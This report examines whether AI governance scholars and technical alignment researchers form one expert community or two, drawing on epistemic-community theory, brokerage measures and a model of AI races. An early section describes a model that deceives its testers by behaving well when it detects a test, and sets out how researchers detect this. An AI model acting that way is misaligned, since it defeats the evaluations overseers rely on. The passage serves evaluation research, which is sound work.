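# AI governance scholars and technical alignment researchers: one expert community or two?

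## Who AI governance scholars are and how they differ from technical alignment researchers

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because people lose control of very capable systems. Two groups of researchers do much of the work. Technical alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, mainly through experiments, engineering and mathematics. AI governance scholars study the rules, institutions and incentives that shape how companies build AI and how people use it.

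Neither label is precise. Technical safety work includes more than alignment in the strict sense. It also covers interpretability (trying to work out what happens inside a neural network), security against people who try to break a model's safeguards, and evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Governance is broader still. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), one of the first groups in the field, now works on the regulation of the most advanced models, risk decisions inside AI companies, competition between the United States and China, military uses of AI, and jobs and growth. Much of that work has little to do with whether a model does what its makers intend. An economist who studies the cost of building data centres, for example, can be a governance scholar without needing an opinion on alignment.

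### One worry, two jobs

The difference between the two groups is easiest to see where they share a concern. Both worry, for example, that a model may deceive its testers by behaving well when it detects a test and differently in ordinary use.

A technical researcher treats this as a measurement problem. She might write pairs of tasks that are identical except that one of each pair carries signs of a test, run the model many times on both, and compare how often it breaks its instructions. A gap between the two rates is evidence that the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. But the model may recognize that the version meant to look real is also a test, in which case the gap disappears and the result means nothing. To find out how far to trust the test, she may deliberately train a deceptive model and check that the test catches it. She may also look for traces of deception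 in the model's internal activity instead of its answers.

A governance scholar asks whether the company that built the model, an outside evaluator or a government institute must run the test. It matters who chooses the test and who pays for it, because a company competing with rivals has a reason to pick an easy test and stop at the first pass. An outside evaluator needs access to the model, perhaps to a version without its usual safeguards, and somebody has to require the company to grant it. The scholar also asks when the test must happen, since a company's own staff may use a model for months before the public does, and what must happen if the model fails. The company might have to delay the release, tell a regulator or merely publish a paragraph about the failure, and each of these requirements changes how hard the company will look for failures.

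Governance scholars depend on technical alignment researchers most heavily for the error rates of tests. If a test for deception misses three deceptive models in ten, a rule that allows the release of any model that passes is a bad rule, and only people who understand the test can tell the scholars so. Alignment researchers depend less on governance scholars. They can run an excellent experiment on deception without any view about who should have to repeat it, although the results may then change nothing. Some researchers work on connecting the two, building the tests and verification tools that rules need to function, in a field called technical AI governance.

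### Where governance scholars work

Outside companies and governments, most governance scholars work at specialist institutes, university policy centres, general think tanks or academic programmes.

Allan Dafoe founded GovAI, the specialist institute, at Yale in 2016, when he was a professor there. It became an academic centre at Oxford in 2018 and left the university in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit under Ben Garfinkel, still its executive director. It has an office in London and a permanent one in Washington, which it announced in November (GovAI 2026). GovAI's staff list, *Team*, has 60 names in late 2026, and only 27 of them have research job titles. Many of the others recruit for or run the fellowships, which now take in more than a hundred full-time participants a year, so GovAI is nearly as much a training school as a research institute.

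The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), founded in 2019, is a policy centre in Georgetown University's school of foreign service in Washington. Helen Toner, who helped to found it, became interim executive director in September 2025 (CSET, *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, 2025) and has since become executive director. CSET's *Our Team* directory lists 56 people, or 49 without the non-resident fellows and affiliates. They include data scientists, software engineers and a machine-learning engineer as well as policy analysts.

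CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists seven research teams, only one of which works on governance. The others cover military applications, cybersecurity, biotechnology, data, the workforce, and China's technology programmes. One of the centre's most prominent studies that year examined nearly 3,000 Chinese defence contract awards to see how commercial firms help the army adopt AI, a topic that has little to do with alignment. A closed-door workshop on whether AI will come to automate AI research was closer to the technical researchers' concerns. The experts there disagreed strongly, and CSET identified where they really differed and what data might settle the disagreement.

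RAND is a general think tank. It began in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. Government agencies, foundations and companies fund its work on security, health care, education and many other subjects. Its president is Jason Matheny. *How many employees does The RAND have?* (2026), from the data firm Revelio Labs, gives an outside estimate of 2,087 total staff in June 2026, most of whom work on things other than AI.

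The relevant part of RAND is its Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), which RAND formed in November 2025 by merging a centre on technology and security policy with one on biological threats. CAST has about 75 full-time staff, some of them biosecurity specialists, according to the RAND job notice *Associate Director of Operations, CAST*. RAND says CAST studies, among other subjects, the computing power that advanced AI needs, the security of AI systems against theft and attack, energy supply, and legal and policy options. CAST also runs Canary, a project with the AI evaluation organisation METR that tests what frontier models could contribute to biological risk.

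CAST's founding director, Sella Nevo, came from Google, where he led a team that used machine learning for problems such as flood forecasting. In an interview for RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), he described the centre's key role as bringing the technology, national security and policy communities together. But the centre does more than connect them, since it also designs its own evaluations and has written recommendations for data centres that could withstand attack by the most capable states.

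Academic programmes are smaller or more mixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is led by Robert Trager, a social scientist who specialises in international relations, and Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning. According to Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026), it prepares graduates from both technical and policy backgrounds for careers in government, industry and civil society. The publications are also mixed. Oxford Martin School lists a paper on "token taxes" as an answer to the economic risks of AI and another on the geometry of how earlier turns in a conversation trap a language model.

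Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs is much older. It began in 1973 with the biochemist Paul Doty, who, by the centre's account, saw that universities offered no proper courses on arms control. Meghan O'Sullivan directs it today. AI is one of many subjects there, alongside nuclear weapons, energy and diplomacy. The centre welcomed more than fifty research fellows and visiting scholars this autumn (Belfer Center, 2026). The new faculty include Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who is now an assistant professor of public policy.

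Casper and Anka Reuel lead a laboratory at the center. According to the Belfer Center's *Technical AI Governance Research*, the laboratory examines "which governance interventions work and why" and builds the measuring tools that this requires. One of its projects gathered 85,633 conversational turns from seven datasets, with users' consent, to see how people use AI. The data showed that company reports overstate work uses. Anthropic's method, applied to the same data, would have filtered out 48% of the conversations. This finding would be useful to a policymaker who relied on company figures, even though it doesn't concern any rule or treaty.

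### How many there are

The fullest head count, from 2025, gives about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical safety work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The person who made it searched the web, with help from an AI research tool, for organisations that do this work and recorded a staff number for each after visiting its website. Where only part of an organisation worked on safety, the number was partly a guess. The technical list came to 620 current staff at 68 active organisations, and the non-technical list to 489 staff at 45.

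These figures are rough. A list of organisations misses people in ordinary computer science departments who do safety work without the label. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI made this objection and said the centre had about 18 technical staff, where the list had 10. An academic at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said the list overcounted, because only about a quarter of the 25 people listed for that centre worked on the risks of very advanced AI. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other.

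The larger problem for this report is that "non-technical" covers far more than governance scholarship. Of the 489 people, 79 work for organisations that the list classes as advocacy, such as PauseAI. Another 85 work for three public bodies: the EU AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A further 20 work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, 20 at the forecasting group Epoch AI, 15 at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and six at two small organisations that monitor AI companies or support whistleblowers. That leaves about 260 at research institutes and policy groups.

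That figure is too low, because the list omits RAND, the Oxford initiative and the Belfer Center, and CAST alone would add several dozen. A cruder measure gives a similar number. In 2022 about 45 researchers on Google Scholar listed "AI governance" as a field; by 2025 more than 300 did. A fair guess is therefore 300 to 400 governance scholars in 2025, compared with 600 or more technical researchers. Both groups have probably grown since. GovAI, which the estimate put at 40, now has 60 staff, although some of that difference may come from the estimate's use of guessed shares.

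### People on both sides of the line

The same count shows that organisations are hard to divide between the two fields. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is on both lists, with 50 technical staff and 25 in governance. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are also on both lists.

Individual careers also cross between the two communities. Dafoe, GovAI's founder, is now senior director of frontier strategy and governance at Google DeepMind. Jade Leung helped to found and lead GovAI, worked at OpenAI, and is now chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and the British prime minister's adviser on AI. Casper and Nevo moved in the other direction, from computer science into policy institutions. If people are classified by their main subject rather than their degree, Casper is a governance scholar because he studies which governance measures succeed,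 though he could also referee the technical papers.

Company policy staff are hard to classify. Much of their work resembles that of a scholar at GovAI, since they think about which evaluation results should delay a release and who inside the company should decide. They also see the results, which outside scholars often do not. But their employer has a product to sell, and officials have to allow for that when taking their advice, which they need not do with an academic. Staff of government institutes have a different limit, because they can hardly attack the policy of the government they work for.

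Governance institutions also share people. Trager holds posts at both GovAI and Oxford, Toner sits on GovAI's board, and RAND's *Leadership* lists O'Sullivan as a trustee. These few overlaps prove little, but they are a reason not to count every institute's opinion as independent.

### Whose word counts as expert

In the example of the deceptive model, an official might have to consider a bill that would let a company release a model once it passes the deception test. The researcher who built the test opposes the bill because too many deceptive models would pass, and a pass would reassure people who ought to stay worried. The governance scholar supports it because companies would have to start testing and reporting. She argues that a better test could replace the weak one later, whereas without a law there would be nothing to improve. Both are experts, and the official has no way to check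 either one's claims.

What the official should do depends on what governance scholars are. They may be an expert community of their own, with knowledge of institutions that technical researchers lack. In that case, the scholar's judgement about how companies respond to a weak rule deserves weight even when the person who built the test disagrees. Or they may be brokers who connect researchers and governments that have little direct contact. Then the official should check whether the scholar has reported the technical findings accurately, and should take disputed points to the researchers themselves.

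A third possibility is that both belong to a single AI safety community and share its assumptions. Their disagreement over the bill would then be about tactics. The official would have more reason to worry when they agree than when they disagree, because their opinions might not be independent.

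## How to tell a separate expert community from a group of brokers

An official deciding how far to trust a governance scholar needs a way to recognise an expert community. The best-known one comes from international relations. In *Introduction*, which opens a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Peter Haas (1992) asked how governments decide what they want when a problem is too technical for them to know where their interests lie. In several of the issue's cases, such as the damage to the ozone layer, officials turned to a network of experts, whose account of the problem shaped what the officials asked for. Haas called such a network an epistemic community. Its members are professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy in that domain requires.

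### What the members have to share

Experts form a community in Haas's sense only if they share four things, though they may come from different disciplines. The first is principled beliefs, the values that give them a reason to act. Governance scholars might all hold, for instance, that a company should not expose the public to a grave risk without being held accountable. The second is causal beliefs about what produces a problem and which policies would change it, such as the belief that competition makes companies cut their safety testing short and that a legal duty to test would prevent this. The third is notions of validity, or standards for what counts as good evidence. One group may accept a careful comparison with the history of nuclear regulation, while another accepts only a controlled experiment. The fourth is a policy enterprise, a set of policy problems to which they apply their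 expertise, presumably because they think people will be better off for it.

Haas did not require members to be natural scientists, so studying institutions does not disqualify governance scholars. He wanted to explain how experts influence policy, and he said that a community's shared beliefs need not be true. The political scientist Mai'a Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, recalls an example from the same special issue. American arms control experts based their advice on scenarios of nuclear war that nobody could test. Policymakers treated the theory as proven anyway, and it became the basis for cooperation under the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Much of the argument about catastrophic risk from AI also concerns events that have not happened, so governance scholars could meet all four of Haas's criteria and still be badly wrong.

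### Communities, professions and lobbies

Haas drew a chart to separate epistemic communities from the other groups that take part in policy debates. Its main contents are these:

| Kind of group | Shares principled beliefs | Shares causal beliefs | Agrees on a knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interest group or social movement | Yes | No | No |
| Discipline or profession | No | Yes | Yes |
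| Legislators and government agencies | No | No | No |

Members of an interest group or a social movement share values without having to agree on causes. A campaign to slow down AI can include people who fear that nobody could control it and illustrators who object to the use of their drawings as training data. Members of a profession can share causal beliefs but hold different values. Machine-learning researchers broadly agree on how to train a network and measure its performance, but some want strict regulation and others want none. Government agencies, in Haas's account, work largely to protect their missions and budgets. A coalition of agencies can still want the same policy without sharing any beliefs about it.

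Haas's example of a profession is economics, because economists as a whole share methods and a body of knowledge but no commitment to particular goals. Keynesian economists, who want governments to counter recessions, may be an epistemic community because they bring shared views to a concrete set of policies. This suggests that "AI governance scholars" may be too large a group to ask about. If there is a community, it may consist only of the people who work on rules for the most advanced models.

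An alliance can also look like a single community, so joint work is weak evidence that two groups are one. During efforts to control pollution in the Mediterranean, several groups of natural scientists worked alongside a community of ecologists. These scientists shared some but not all of the ecologists' causal beliefs and policy concerns, so Haas did not count them as members of that community. Technical alignment researchers who write a paper or sign a letter with governance scholars could likewise be allies.

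The chart doesn't show how to classify a mixed case, and AI safety may well be one. If governance scholars and technical researchers share values but disagree about what counts as evidence, it isn't clear whether Haas would call them one community or two. In the chart, causal beliefs and an agreed knowledge base always go together, and notions of validity have no column of their own. Cross notes that another political scientist, Claire Dunlop, had already complained that Haas never said which of his criteria matters most.

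Haas suggested identifying a community's members by looking for names that recur on delegations to meetings between governments, and among the people who draft background reports or brief diplomats. A researcher would then establish what these people believe from their early publications, testimony to legislatures, and interviews. This is easier in fields that use equations, because the researcher can check whether two people's models contain the same variables. Governance scholars seldom state their causal beliefs so precisely, so researchers have to rely more on surveys and on the scholars' recommendations.

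### When the evidence turns against a belief

Haas also wrote that members of an expert community, unlike those of an interest group, would withdraw from the policy debate if they met anomalies that undermined their causal beliefs.

The scholar who supports the deception-test bill does so because she believes that a legal duty to test will make companies test more. If good studies of other industries showed that firms under such a duty do only the minimum the law requires and drop the better tests they used to run voluntarily, a scholar who belongs to an epistemic community should stop arguing for the bill, or at least stop arguing for it on this ground, whereas a lobbyist would look for a new argument. The official cannot judge the error rate of a deception test, but he can check whether a group has given up any of its recommendations over the past ten years.

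The test is hard to apply in practice. Haas accepted that new information may start intense debates inside a community, and that its members may then refine their ideas and reach a new consensus. A group could therefore describe any retreat as a refinement. The scholar might also have had several reasons for the bill from the start, such as the data it would give regulators, so she could honestly drop one reason and keep the policy. An observer therefore has to know which causal belief the policy rested on before the contrary evidence appeared. Governance scholars stated such a belief fairly clearly when they argued for compute thresholds, so these are a good case for trying Haas's test. Compute thresholds are rules that apply to AI models trained with more than a set number of calculations.

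Haas wrote that the ties between members of an expert community give them moral support for unpopular views and make them less likely to recant. But those ties will also make it harder for members to withdraw a view when the evidence goes against it. If their friendships and shared institutions became strong enough, the community could behave like a lobby.

Still, Haas could point to experts who kept to their evidence when they had strong reasons not to. Atmospheric scientists stuck to their scientific beliefs against the immediate economic interests of the company that employed them. C. Everett Koop, the US Surgeon General, personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it on medical grounds. A Catholic priest trained in carbon dating offered evidence against the claim that the Turin shroud was Christ's. Haas chose these examples to make a point, so they aren't evidence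 of how common such behaviour is. But they do show that people can be honest experts whatever their employer or creed, which is a reason to judge the policy staff of AI companies by what they say about evidence as well as by who pays them.

### Strong and weak communities

Two decades after Haas, Cross argued that researchers had treated epistemic communities as either existing or not. She proposed that they vary in strength, and that more cohesive communities are more likely to influence policy. A group whose members agree seems more legitimate to outsiders, who take the agreement as a sign that the people best placed to know have thought the matter through.

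Cross measured cohesion by professionalism, which she broke down into selection and training, the frequency and quality of meetings, shared professional norms, and common culture. A community does not need to score well on all four. Competitive selection and long training produce people whose expertise outsiders recognise and who already have something in common. Meetings matter most when they are small, informal and face to face. Professional norms are rules for disagreeing and reaching agreement, which members can rely on even when they differ over substance. Cross defined common culture as a sense of purpose and identity strong enough to keep the group together in bad times.

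Cross's clearest example is the European Union's Military Committee, in which generals and admirals represent their countries. They told her that they easily reach consensus on their advice because they have similar training and overlapping careers. Those who receive firm orders from home to oppose an existing consensus often stay away and send a deputy to read the instructions out. However, Cross's evidence comes largely from interviews with the committee's members, who may describe it as more harmonious than it is.

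The link between cohesion and influence is a hypothesis, and Cross said that testing it would take comparative studies. The causation may also run the other way, because a group that officials listen to will attract money for fellowships and conferences, which will make it more cohesive. Cross also observed that strong social ties can help members overcome an initial disagreement on substance and so become more persuasive. An official who hears a united recommendation therefore cannot tell whether the experts agreed because of the evidence or because they like and trust one another.

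Cross and Haas also differ about which experts qualify. Haas put more stress on peer review and scientific method in his later work. Cross thought scientific knowledge was not inherently special, and she extended the concept to diplomats, military officers and religious leaders. Governance scholars who publish policy reports and seldom write for journals could form a strong community by Cross's standard if they had common training and norms, but their claim would be weaker by Haas's later standard.

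She did set limits on what counts as an epistemic community. Activists for a free Tibet don't qualify, because they are motivated by a moral cause rather than professional expertise. Neither do the political scientists at a large annual conference, because they agree on too little policy. One profession can also produce several competing communities, as happened among experts who disagreed about the causes of AIDS. So governance scholars could be several communities rather than one.

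Some critics doubt the concept itself. David Toke argued that Haas gave experts too much credit for shaping what decision-makers think, and interest groups and social movements too little. Dunlop, in *Epistemic Communities*, a reply to Toke, agreed that the relationship between expert communities and other groups is a problem, but thought he had misread Haas as ranking experts above everyone else. Demortain (2017) questioned the word "community" because experts, international agencies and others seem to produce policy knowledge together. If that is true of AI, a good rule on deception tests might come out of months of argument among researchers, scholars, companies and officials, and it would make little sense to ask which group knew how to write it.

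### What brokers do

Brokerage depends on position in a network, not on beliefs. Zádor, Zhu and colleagues, in *A Weighted and Normalized Gould–Fernandez brokerage measure*, give the common definition of a broker as someone who connects people or groups that are otherwise unconnected. Brokers may benefit because they hear more varied information than others do, hear it sooner, and can control what they pass on.

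In 1989 the sociologists Roger Gould and Roberto Fernandez turned the idea into something that one can count. R Documentation's *Perform a Gould-Fernandez Brokerage Analysis*, the manual page for a program that does the counting, states the rule exactly. A person brokers between a sender and a receiver if information goes from the sender to that person and on to the receiver, and the sender has no direct tie to the receiver. Gould and Fernandez then sorted brokers into five roles according to the groups that the three people belong to:

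- A coordinator connects two members of the broker's own group, as when one governance scholar passes a colleague's finding to another.
- A consultant, or itinerant broker, connects two members of a group to which the broker does not belong. A governance scholar might put a problem from one company's alignment researchers to a researcher at a rival company.
- A gatekeeper receives something from an outsider and passes it to the broker's own group. A scholar who reads the alignment literature and tells colleagues which papers matter is a gatekeeper.
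- A representative carries something from the broker's own group to an outsider, such as an official.
- A liaison connects two people from different groups and belongs to neither group.

People who think of governance scholars as brokers usually have the liaison in mind, a broker who belongs to neither of the groups they connect. UF/IFAS Extension, the University of Florida's advisory service, gives the example of an educator in its own work who brings university researchers' findings to the general public. According to the William T. Grant Foundation, a gatekeeper is well placed to filter information because they speak the same language as their audience, while a liaison is well placed to combine the specialised knowledge of both sides.

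### A network of six people

A small example with two technical researchers (T1 and T2), two governance scholars (G1 and G2) and two officials (P1 and P2) shows how the counting works and where it can mislead. Both researchers tell G1 about their results. G1 passes information to P1 and G2, and G2 briefs P2. T1 also talks to P1 directly, which makes six ties in total.

G1 hears from two people and speaks to two, which gives four pairs to check:

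- T1 to P1: G1 is not a broker here, because T1 talks to P1 directly.
- T2 to P1: G1 is a liaison, because T2 has no tie to P1 and the three people come from three groups.
- T1 to G2: G1 is a gatekeeper, because the information enters G1's own group.
- T2 to G2: G1 is a gatekeeper again.

G2 hears only from G1 and speaks only to P2. G1 has no tie to P2, so G2 is a representative once. Only G1 and G2 can be brokers, because nobody sends anything to the technical researchers and the officials pass nothing on. G1 is a liaison once and a gatekeeper twice.

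If T2 starts talking to P1, G1's only liaison role disappears, even if G1 still tells P1 exactly the same things. *Stabilizing brokerage* (Golub, Stovel and Meyersson Milgrom, 2011) describes brokerage as a fragile relationship, which makes sense because a single new contact can end it. A governance scholar whose value lies in access to alignment researchers could lose that value once the official can contact those researchers directly.

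P2 still knows no technical researcher, and everything P2 learns about alignment comes through G1 and then G2. The two scholars together connect researchers with an official, but Gould and Fernandez's method covers only paths with one person in the middle, so neither scholar is a liaison on this path. A count of liaisons can therefore miss a whole group that connects two others.

The result also depends on how the analyst divides people into groups. If the analyst treats technical researchers and governance scholars as a single AI safety community and keeps the original six ties, G1 becomes a coordinator twice, for T1 to G2 and T2 to G2, and a representative once, for T2 to P1. G2 is still a representative once. No gatekeepers or liaisons remain. So a count of roles cannot show whether the two groups are separate, because the analyst has to decide that before counting.

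LibreTexts' *Brokerage*, a chapter from an online textbook, warns that dividing a connected population into groups will produce brokers, even if the division is random. The chapter therefore compares the observed counts with those expected by chance. In a network of ten organisations that exchanged information, the two busiest brokers had profiles close to what chance would produce. Six imaginary people are too few for this comparison, but a study of real governance scholars would need to make it.

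A further weakness is that the simple method treats one phone call as equal to a weekly meeting. Zádor and colleagues correct this by weighing ties. In their version G1 brokers between T1 and P1 if

1/(contact between T1 and G1) + 1/(contact between G1 and P1) < 1/(contact between T1 and P1).

If T1 and G1 talk ten times a year, G1 and P1 also talk ten times, and T1 and P1 talk once, the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 1, so G1 counts as a broker despite the direct tie between T1 and P1. If T1 and P1 talk five times a year instead, the right side falls to 0.2 and G1 no longer counts. This test matches ordinary experience better, since an official who has met an alignment researcher once still needs the scholar.

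Even a good measure of position doesn't capture what people do with it. *Brokerage as a Process* (2014) distinguishes the structure, in which a third party stands between two others, from the third party's behaviour. Some brokers only pass things between the two sides. Others, whom sociologists call the *tertius gaudens* (the third who rejoices), profit from keeping the sides apart. The *tertius iungens* (the third who joins) introduces them to each other. A governance scholar who holds a workshop where T2 meets P1 is acting as a *tertius iungens*, and if the workshop connects the two, the scholar's liaison score goes down.

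### Institutions that answer to both sides

Organisations can also connect science and politics, and David Guston described those with this purpose as boundary organisations. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) sets three conditions for a boundary organisation. It gives people the chance to create things that both scientists and politicians can use for their own purposes. It involves people from both sides, along with professionals who often mediate between them. It also has a distinct line of accountability to each side.

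A scientist can use a patent to establish who made a discovery first, and a politician can use the same patent to judge whether research money was well spent. A report on a deception test could work the same way. The researcher would publish it as a finding about the model, and the regulator would use it to decide whether the company may release the model.

Accountability is the condition most institutions would fail. One organisation the workshop examined, the Health Effects Institute, supports and reviews research relevant to regulating air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry it regulates fund the institute jointly. Either can withdraw its money, so the institute has to satisfy both. An independent AI governance institute funded by foundation grants may know alignment researchers and officials equally well and serve them honestly, but neither group can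 hold it to account. By Guston's standard, it is therefore a broker and not a boundary organisation.

An organization that answers to two groups can still be abolished. Guston and colleagues also discuss the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on science and technology and had a reputation for political neutrality. A new Republican majority abolished the office in 1995, mainly to show it was serious about cutting spending.

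### A community can also be a broker

Under these definitions, a group can be both a community and a broker. Calling governance scholars a community describes what they believe and how they judge evidence, while calling them brokers describes whom they connect. Haas described epistemic communities as channels that carry new ideas from societies to governments, and as gatekeepers who control which ideas enter institutions. In the network of six people, G1 and G2 could share every belief on Haas's list and still carry T2's results to P2.

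Whether governance scholars are a separate expert community or only brokers still matters to an official deciding how much weight to give their judgement. One way to tell is to see whether officials keep consulting the scholars after getting to know the technical researchers directly. They will have less need of the scholars if all the scholars did was connect the two groups, but will still consult them if they have knowledge of their own.

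The number of meetings with officials is weak evidence that a group is an expert community. Haas pointed out that governments sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, and can later blame the experts if it fails. The timing of the meetings is slightly more useful. Haas expected officials to turn to experts mainly after a crisis or a shock, but Cross replied that uncertainty is so common that a cohesive community is always at work. Scholars who meet officials only in the weeks after an alarming incident may still be a community, but on Cross's view they are probably a weak one.

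Training is also poor evidence on its own. Two people with the same degree can belong to different communities, and Haas expected a community to draw on several disciplines. People's beliefs, and what they do when a belief proves wrong, are better evidence. The table gives the predictions of each position in its pure form, including the possibility that governance scholars form several communities. A real group could fit one row on beliefs and another on contact with officials.

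| Position | Beliefs | Training | Contrary evidence | Contact with officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance scholars are a community of their own | They share values, causal beliefs about companies and states, and standards of evidence, and technical researchers do not share the full set | They learn the work from one another, in programmes that few technical researchers attend | They give up or narrow a policy when evidence undermines the belief about institutions on which it rests | Officials want their judgement even when technical researchers are easy to reach |
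| Governance scholars are brokers | They have no distinctive causal beliefs, and their views follow those of the researchers they know | They have mixed backgrounds, with enough technical knowledge to read the research and enough policy experience to explain it | They pass on new technical findings, including unwelcome ones, and change their advice when the researchers change their minds | They connect officials with researchers whom the officials do not know, and matter less as direct contact grows |
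| Both groups belong to one AI safety community | Both groups share values, causal beliefs and standards of evidence, and differ mainly in what they work on | Both enter through the same programmes and move easily between the two kinds of job | Both groups revise a shared belief together, or resist the evidence together | Officials hear much the same message from either group |
| Governance scholars form several communities | They fall into clusters that agree internally and disagree with one another about values or causes | Each cluster has its own disciplines and institutes | Evidence that changes one cluster's advice leaves another's as it was | The clusters compete for officials' attention and give conflicting advice |

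## The case that governance scholars form a community of their own

The best reason to treat governance scholars as a separate community is that they would still have work to do if alignment researchers succeeded completely. In the essay *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) distinguished three problems that extremely capable AI would raise. The first is making the AI safe, which is the alignment researchers' job. The second is managing the competition to build it, in which developers who expect the winner to take everything have a strong incentive to cut corners. The third, which Dafoe called constitution design, is deciding who controls the system and who shares in the wealth it produces if one developer does win. Alignment doesn't solve this third problem, since a perfectly aligned system in the hands of one company would do what that company wanted.

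Progress on one of these problems can reduce the need for progress on the other. If companies felt less pressure to hurry, alignment researchers would have more time, and if making AI safe took little time or money, competition would do less damage. Technical work can also help governance directly, since a method for verifying what a country's AI systems do would make it easier for governments to reach an agreement. Road safety has a similar division of labour. Better brakes and lower speed limits both prevent crashes, and each makes the other less urgent, but designing brakes doesn't teach an engineer which speed limits drivers will obey.

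Dafoe also guessed that about 80% of the value of governance research comes from something other than its answers, such as the competence, contacts and authority that researchers gain. For AI safety research he put that share lower, though still above half. His main example was international control of AI. He argued that any plan drafted many years ahead is almost certain to fail, because its success will depend on details that nobody can foresee. The attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on Truman, Stalin and Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan and, in Dafoe's view, distorted it. Governments will therefore need people they trust who have already thought about the problem, he concluded.

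If Dafoe is right, the field's main product is a group of experts, which is close to what Haas meant by a community. But these experts could be useful without agreeing on anything, and the percentages are only Dafoe's estimate of the value of his own field.

### Harm without a culprit

Haas also required shared causal beliefs. The one that best fits governance scholars is that competent, well-meaning people will take dangerous risks if their situation rewards them. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called the resulting danger structural risk, which comes from the incentives and environment in which everybody acts. Until then, analysts had mostly sorted AI risks into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system does something its makers didn't intend. Both of those categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and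 so to a bad user or a careless engineer.

They illustrated it with the fatal crash of one of Uber's self-driving cars in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. More skilled engineers might have built a better braking system, but they would have been under the same pressure to switch it off.

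To tell whether a risk is structural, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the danger would remain if one person behaved differently. They compare structural risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Technology can also help create such dangerous conditions. If AI made it easier to track missile submarines, a country might escalate early in a crisis because it feared losing its ability to retaliate. AI would then have made war more likely, even if the war itself could be fought without it. They conclude that social scientists and historians should join the technical experts, because these scholars study how bad outcomes come about without anybody wanting them.

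Structural risk is more a way of looking at harms than a separate category of them. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that draws on Zwetsloot's and Dafoe's work, makes this point with the Uber crash, which was partly an accident and partly the result of bad incentives. So it makes little sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural and assign that share to governance scholars. They can make the weaker claim that they ask a distinctive question about the same harms that alignment researchers study.

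### Why rivals race when they know the danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already turned the idea that competition erodes safety into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

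If two equally skilled teams value only winning and both choose full safety, each has an even chance of winning and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, it is certain to win and has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, so it expects 0.9 and its rival expects nothing. The rival could match the cut, leaving each team with 0.45, which is less than at the start, but it does better by going to 0.8 and winning for certain. At every level above zero, a team gains by going slightly lower than the other, so the cuts continue until neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

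Neither team in this story makes a mistake, and both know the exact probability of disaster at every step, so alignment researchers could not tell them anything new by warning them. The strongest part of the case for a separate expertise is that knowing the danger doesn't remove the reason to race.

The race is less deadly if one team has a lead, or if the teams mind losing less. Write d for the leader's advantage in skill and e for what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. Enmity runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so a team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − d, and can expect no more than s − d from doing so. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It will therefore hold back as long as

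s − d ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader can choose a safety level of at most d/e, its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the maximum safety level is 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the maximum rises to 0.6, even though nobody has learned anything new about making AI safe.

The model also has the surprising result that more information can make disaster more likely. Suppose that differences in skill can be up to twice as large as the advantage a team gains by dropping every precaution, and that two teams compete with an enmity of 1. If neither team knows anybody's skill, including its own, both choose full safety. If each knows only its own, the formulas give a 33% chance of disaster. If both know each other's skill too, the chance rises to 42%, because a team now knows when its rival is close behind. With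 five teams that all know one another's skill, it is 67%.

These numbers are for an imaginary race in which precautions always slow a team down and each team chooses once. A commenter on the Future of Humanity Institute's copy of Dafoe's essay objected that competition often makes products safer, since buyers of cars and baby goods pay extra for safety. On this view, competition erodes AI safety only because an unsafe system harms third parties. Dafoe replied that he meant the safety of the developer and perhaps the world, and mainly the kind that doesn't help anyone win. He added that rivals can sacrifice too much even when each risks only itself. Cars are also a mixed example, because another comment quoted a history of seat belts in which only 2% of Ford buyers paid $27 for them as an option.

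*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes a different part of the theory. It accepts that racing makes AI more dangerous but denies that racing is each country's best choice regardless of what its rival does. It argues that racing makes the rival more likely to race, and that the benefits may be smaller than advocates think. If that is right, leaders who race are making a mistake, and better arguments could change their minds. That would leave more room for persuasion than the 2013 model does.

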